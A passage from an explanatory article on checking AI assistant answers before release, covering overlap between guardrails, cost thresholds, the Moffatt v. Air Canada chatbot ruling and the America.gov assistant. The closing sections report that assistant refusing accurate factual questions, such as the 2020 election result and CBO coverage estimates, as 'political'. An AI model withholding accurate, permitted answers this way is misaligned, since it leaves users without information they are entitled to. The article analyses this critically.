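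*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. Some of that correlation may arise because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

None of these studies measured two guardrails on the same wrong drafts, so the real overlap could be smaller. In Khosravi and Huo's test of PRIME, a fresh call to the same model let through only 6 of 25 wrong judgements. An operator can measure the overlap by running both checks on the same labelled set. With 200 wrong drafts, the first check in the example would miss about 40. The second would catch 32 of those if the misses were independent, or 16 if it repeated 60% of the first check's misses. Pairing a model with a different kind of check, such as code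 that looks up the order record, should reduce the overlap because the two are less likely to fail for the same reason.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

Releasing a wrong answer may harm the user, the operator or both. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that travellers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after they had flown. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for CA$1,630.36, and the airline refused the refund.

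In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal held that a chatbot is part of the company's website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers need not check one part of the site against another. It awarded CA$650.88 in damages, for a total of CA$812.02 with interest and fees.

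Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model. An evidence check could still catch this kind of error, because the reply contradicted the page it linked to.

The ruling has limited reach, partly because it is not a court decision, as Business Law Today notes. The airline relied on its contract terms but didn't supply them, so the tribunal never tested whether such terms could protect a company. The duty of care also came from a commercial relationship, so the ruling may not apply in the same way to a government service such as GOV.UK Chat, whose users remain liable for tax they underpay after a wrong answer.

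Moffatt waited 15 months for the money, and many customers would not have pursued it. This affects where a company sets its threshold. Suppose a wrong answer costs the customer 100, but only one customer in five claims it back. A company that counts only its own payouts would put the average cost at 20 and pass drafts with up to a 29% chance of being wrong. If it also counted customers' losses, the limit would be 3.4%.

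### When a restriction withholds accurate answers

A ban on a topic differs from a threshold because it blocks a draft however likely the draft is to be right. The US government's America.gov assistant, which President Trump launched on 29 September 2026, shows how users can lose an answer this way. According to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), the assistant at first answered that official assessments had found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 election. Asked the same question the next day, it replied, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections."

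The assistant also refused to answer other factual questions. Business Today's *Trump launches redesigned America.gov with AI chatbot* reports that it would not say whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felony charges, calling these "political questions". The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* describes a user asking how many people would lose access to Medicaid and other social services because of Trump's budget law. The assistant first cited a Congressional Budget Office estimate that 10.4 million people would become uninsured by 2034. A day later, it refused to give such estimates.

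The cause of the refusals is not established, although The New Republic's headline blames Trump. AFP said it was unclear whether officials had changed the settings, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site. The refusals were also inconsistent. AFP still got an answer on 30 September about whether inflation under President Biden was the worst ever, while The New Republic reports a refusal on much the same question. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that some users got answers and others got refusals. The reports don't establish whether an output guardrail was involved, and a filter on the questions or a change to the model's instructions could produce the same replies.

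A government assistant has good reason to avoid partisan opinion, and GOV.UK Chat's rules also exclude political rhetoric. But whether a refusal counts as an error depends on the rule's wording. Refusing to state an election result is a false alarm if the rule bans only opinion, but correct if it bans every question about past elections. In the second case, a test of the check would record no error, even though the user missed out on an accurate answer. To find out how often this happens, reviewers would have to read the refused questions and count how many the assistant could have answered from the government's published records.
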